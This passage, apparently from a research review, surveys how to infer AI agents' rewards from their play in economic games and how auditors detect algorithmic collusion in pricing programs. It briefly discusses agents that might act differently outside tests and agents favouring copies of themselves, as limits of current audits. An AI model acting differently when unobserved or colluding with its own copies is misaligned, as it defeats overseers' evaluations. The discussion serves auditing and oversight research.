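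Explicit instructions can have large effects too. When Ferraz and colleagues told their models to avoid unequal outcomes, choice rates moved by an average of 64 percentage points in the 17 games where this instruction singles out an action. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff moved choice rates by only 9 points in 96 games, which suggests that the models were mostly doing so already.

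Memory changes behavior even when the task stays the same. Foster asked six models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would differ half the time. An analyst who leaves the history out of the state will see a 50–50 policy and miss that the next choice is almost predictable.

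There is less evidence on whether signs of being tested affect how agents play these games. Foster told the model in every prompt that it was taking part in a decision-making study, so the results can't show how it would play if it believed the money was real. An observer can look for instability by repeating the first run at the end, and by adding a third partner and checking whether the results with the first two predict the results with the third. These checks can't detect an agent that behaves consistently in every test but differently outside of tests.

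Models can also behave similarly while using different internal processes. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. But Ferraz and colleagues found that an internal signal of the payoff difference helped predict the tuned model's choices even after accounting for the payoff difference itself, which wasn't true of the base model. Strengthening the signal in games with a dominant action shifted both models toward that action, but shifted the tuned model more. Examining a model's internals therefore provides evidence that isn't available from its choices alone, though a signal that affects choices in simple games isn't necessarily a goal the model would pursue elsewhere.

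### Pricing programs

An observer of a pricing program may be able to read its objective in the code. A typical learning program maximizes profit, so the unknown is often the cost it subtracts from revenue. Suppose that, given its rival's price, a seller sells 9 − p units at price p. With a cost of c per unit, its profit is (p − c)(9 − p), and the best price is (9 + c)/2. A price of 6 is therefore optimal if the cost is 3 but too high if the cost is 1, since the best price would then be 5.

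*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) examines this problem for audits that use pricing data. A seller can enter a false cost into its program, and the resulting high prices are hard to distinguish from those of a seller that competes honestly but has higher costs. In one of the paper's examples, learning programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium, because their estimates of what each price would earn were inaccurate. So even an auditor who knows the true objective may not be able to predict the prices, and one who assumes the programs' estimates are accurate may infer the wrong cost.

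In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) assume that an auditor can query pricing programs after they have stopped learning. The auditor asks how the programs would respond to every combination of recent prices, then draws a graph with an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow it. The graph can show that the programs would punish a price cut, even if none occurs in normal play. For programs that learned by trial and error, two features of the graph correlated strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion: how many combinations lead directly to the prices where play settles, and how often a single combination lies on the shortest routes between others.

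This method detects collusion without inferring rewards. Querying a program in every state gives the auditor its complete policy, but the theorems on fitting rewards already assume that the analyst knows this policy, so the shaping and averaging ambiguities would both remain. A program that always posts the same price in a given situation reveals even less about its rewards.

### Missing tests

Researchers have mostly tested reward inference on simulated agents they built themselves. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) estimates both the noise and the weights in the players' rewards from the frequencies of joint actions, using synthetic games and a traffic simulation. The experiments by An and Du and by Villin and Dimitrakakis also used simulated agents. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* names pricing programs as an application but doesn't test its method on real ones.

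No published study seems to have inferred unknown rewards from language models playing each other, or from pricing programs in a real market, and then tested whether those rewards predict behavior with new partners. For language models, such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give each agent a private payoff table, let the agents play, and infer the tables from their choices alone. They could then change the partners and compare the agents' behavior with the predictions. The method of Villin and Dimitrakakis would be a natural candidate for inferring the tables, but it assumes that an agent is equally altruistic toward everyone. An agent that favored copies of itself would violate that assumption, so the test should pair agents with both copies of themselves and other agents.
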